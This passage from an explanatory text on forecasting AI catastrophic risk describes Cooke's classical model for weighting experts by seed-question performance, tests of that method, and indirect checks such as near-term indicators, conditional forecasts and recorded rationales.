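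AI models now make such forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' 2%. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July 2026, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters still need to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions. The models' forecast is another opinion to compare with the experts' forecast, and cannot show which is right.

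### Cooke's classical model

Analysts can also use questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind, the *classical model*, and described it in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

Before the real questions, experts answer a set of *seed questions*, often ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, but the experts do not. For AI risk, a seed question might be "How much money will victims of cybercrime report to the FBI as lost next year?" For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

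The three numbers create four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will find 5% of the true values in the bottom band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one. The *calibration score* measures how close the expert came to this. If s is the share of true values that fell in a band and p is the share expected there, the analyst calculates

2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bands

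where N is the number of seed questions. Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value, which is the calibration score. It is close to 1 for an expert whose results match the expected shares and close to 0 for one whose results would be very unlikely from a well-calibrated expert.

Experts scored on calibration alone could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The *information score* counteracts this by measuring how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over all plausible values. For a quantity that could be anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

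Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off receives no weight. The analyst can try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Here is an invented panel that answered 20 of them, before any cut-off:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
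| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Average information score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Share of the weight | 92% | 1% | 7% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside them, when only about 2 should have. Expert C's ranges were so wide that they contained all 20 true values. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would drop out and A would have 93% of the weight.

The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions. If those questions are about how much damage each AI risk will do next year, sorting the averages ranks the risks. Unlike a pooled ranking, this one gives more weight to experts with better records, and overlapping ranges show which neighbouring risks the panel cannot separate.

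### Does weighting by performance work?

Performance weights nearly always look good when tested on the seed questions used to set them. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the combined forecast on the omitted question. He found no clear advantage over equal weights. This test is somewhat unfair to performance weighting, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question, where the extra weight does the most damage.

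Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in 2017, using 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. They repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The improvement came from narrower ranges, which about doubled the information score, but the calibration score was about three-quarters of that for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore still prefer equal weights.

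Seed questions are useful only if people who answer them well also tend to answer the real questions well. This is plausible for an engineer who answers seed questions about pumps and then estimates how often a similar pump will fail, but much less certain for someone who forecasts next year's cybercrime and then the chance of human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was nearly unrelated to views on long-term risk, so weighting people by accuracy would probably have changed the pooled risk estimates little.

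Weighting also cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. Giving the experts all the weight would have raised the forecast, but it would still have been too low. The method can also put nearly all the weight on one or two people, as it did with expert A, which loses much of the benefit of averaging independent errors.

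### Near-term indicators for catastrophes that have not happened

Waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to check a forecast, and waiting without one provides little information. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 and another gives it 0.12%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by only 0.9988/0.8, or about 1.25. Rankings are even harder to check, because if none of the 24 risks on a list causes a catastrophe, all 24 tie and the outcome does not favour any order.

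Those two probabilities come from a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group predicted 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The answers can show which group better understands how AI is developing. But the participants expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Most of their disagreement was about matters that no event before 2030 was likely to settle.

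Near-term outcomes can provide a stronger test when a panel makes bold short-term predictions, as the MIT-led panel did. Under business as usual, its average probabilities of a catastrophe by late 2030 add up to about 0.9 for the five leading risks and at least another 1.3 for the 13 others at 10% or more. The expected number of risks reaching the catastrophic level in five years is therefore at least 2.2. If the risks were independent, the chance that none would reach it would be less than 10%. However, they are far from independent, and the forecast may no longer apply if governments introduce new safeguards. Still, five years without a catastrophe would be some evidence that the panel had overestimated the probability of catastrophe in general, though not that it had ranked the risks in the wrong order.

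Forecasts can also be conditional on something that may happen sooner. In a pilot run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical results (METR, 2025). Conditional forecasts separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what would follow. But only forecasts for the situation that arises can be scored. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will find out whether the experts were right about the risk in a world of slow progress.

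### Different panels and recorded reasons

Another indirect check is to ask groups with different training. If engineers, insurers, public-health specialists and superforecasters all produced the same ranking, an error peculiar to one profession would be unlikely to explain the agreement. When the groups disagree, as they did in the tournament, at least one must be wrong, and the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. But groups with different training can still share an error, as language models from different companies do.

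In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who estimated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Specialists would probably be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested this. Organisers could ask half of a panel for odds and the other half for percentages. If the estimates differed greatly between the halves but the order of the risks did not, the order would at least not depend on the format.

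A panel of AI models may not be independent of human experts, because the models get much of their information from human writing. The models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also search the web before answering, where they can find experts' published forecasts. If the models agree with the experts, they could therefore be repeating what the experts wrote. Researchers can investigate this because AIRO requires each model to submit a short rationale and its main sources with every forecast.

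Human panels can record their reasons in the same way, and researchers can check some of those reasons long before they can check the forecast itself. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some people doubted AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. Researchers could examine how governments have responded to serious accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and how quickly. If the rules usually came late or not at all, forecasts that relied on this argument would deserve less weight.

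Forecasters' reasons can also explain a past mistake and help prevent the next one. When Epoch AI looked into the missed forecast on hacking skills, the written rationales suggested that some people had expected the test to be hard and had not extended the existing trend. The probabilities alone would have shown the error but not its cause. However, checking reasons is most useful for exposing bad arguments. A forecaster can cite only true facts and still misjudge the probability of a catastrophe, because those facts may not be enough to determine it.
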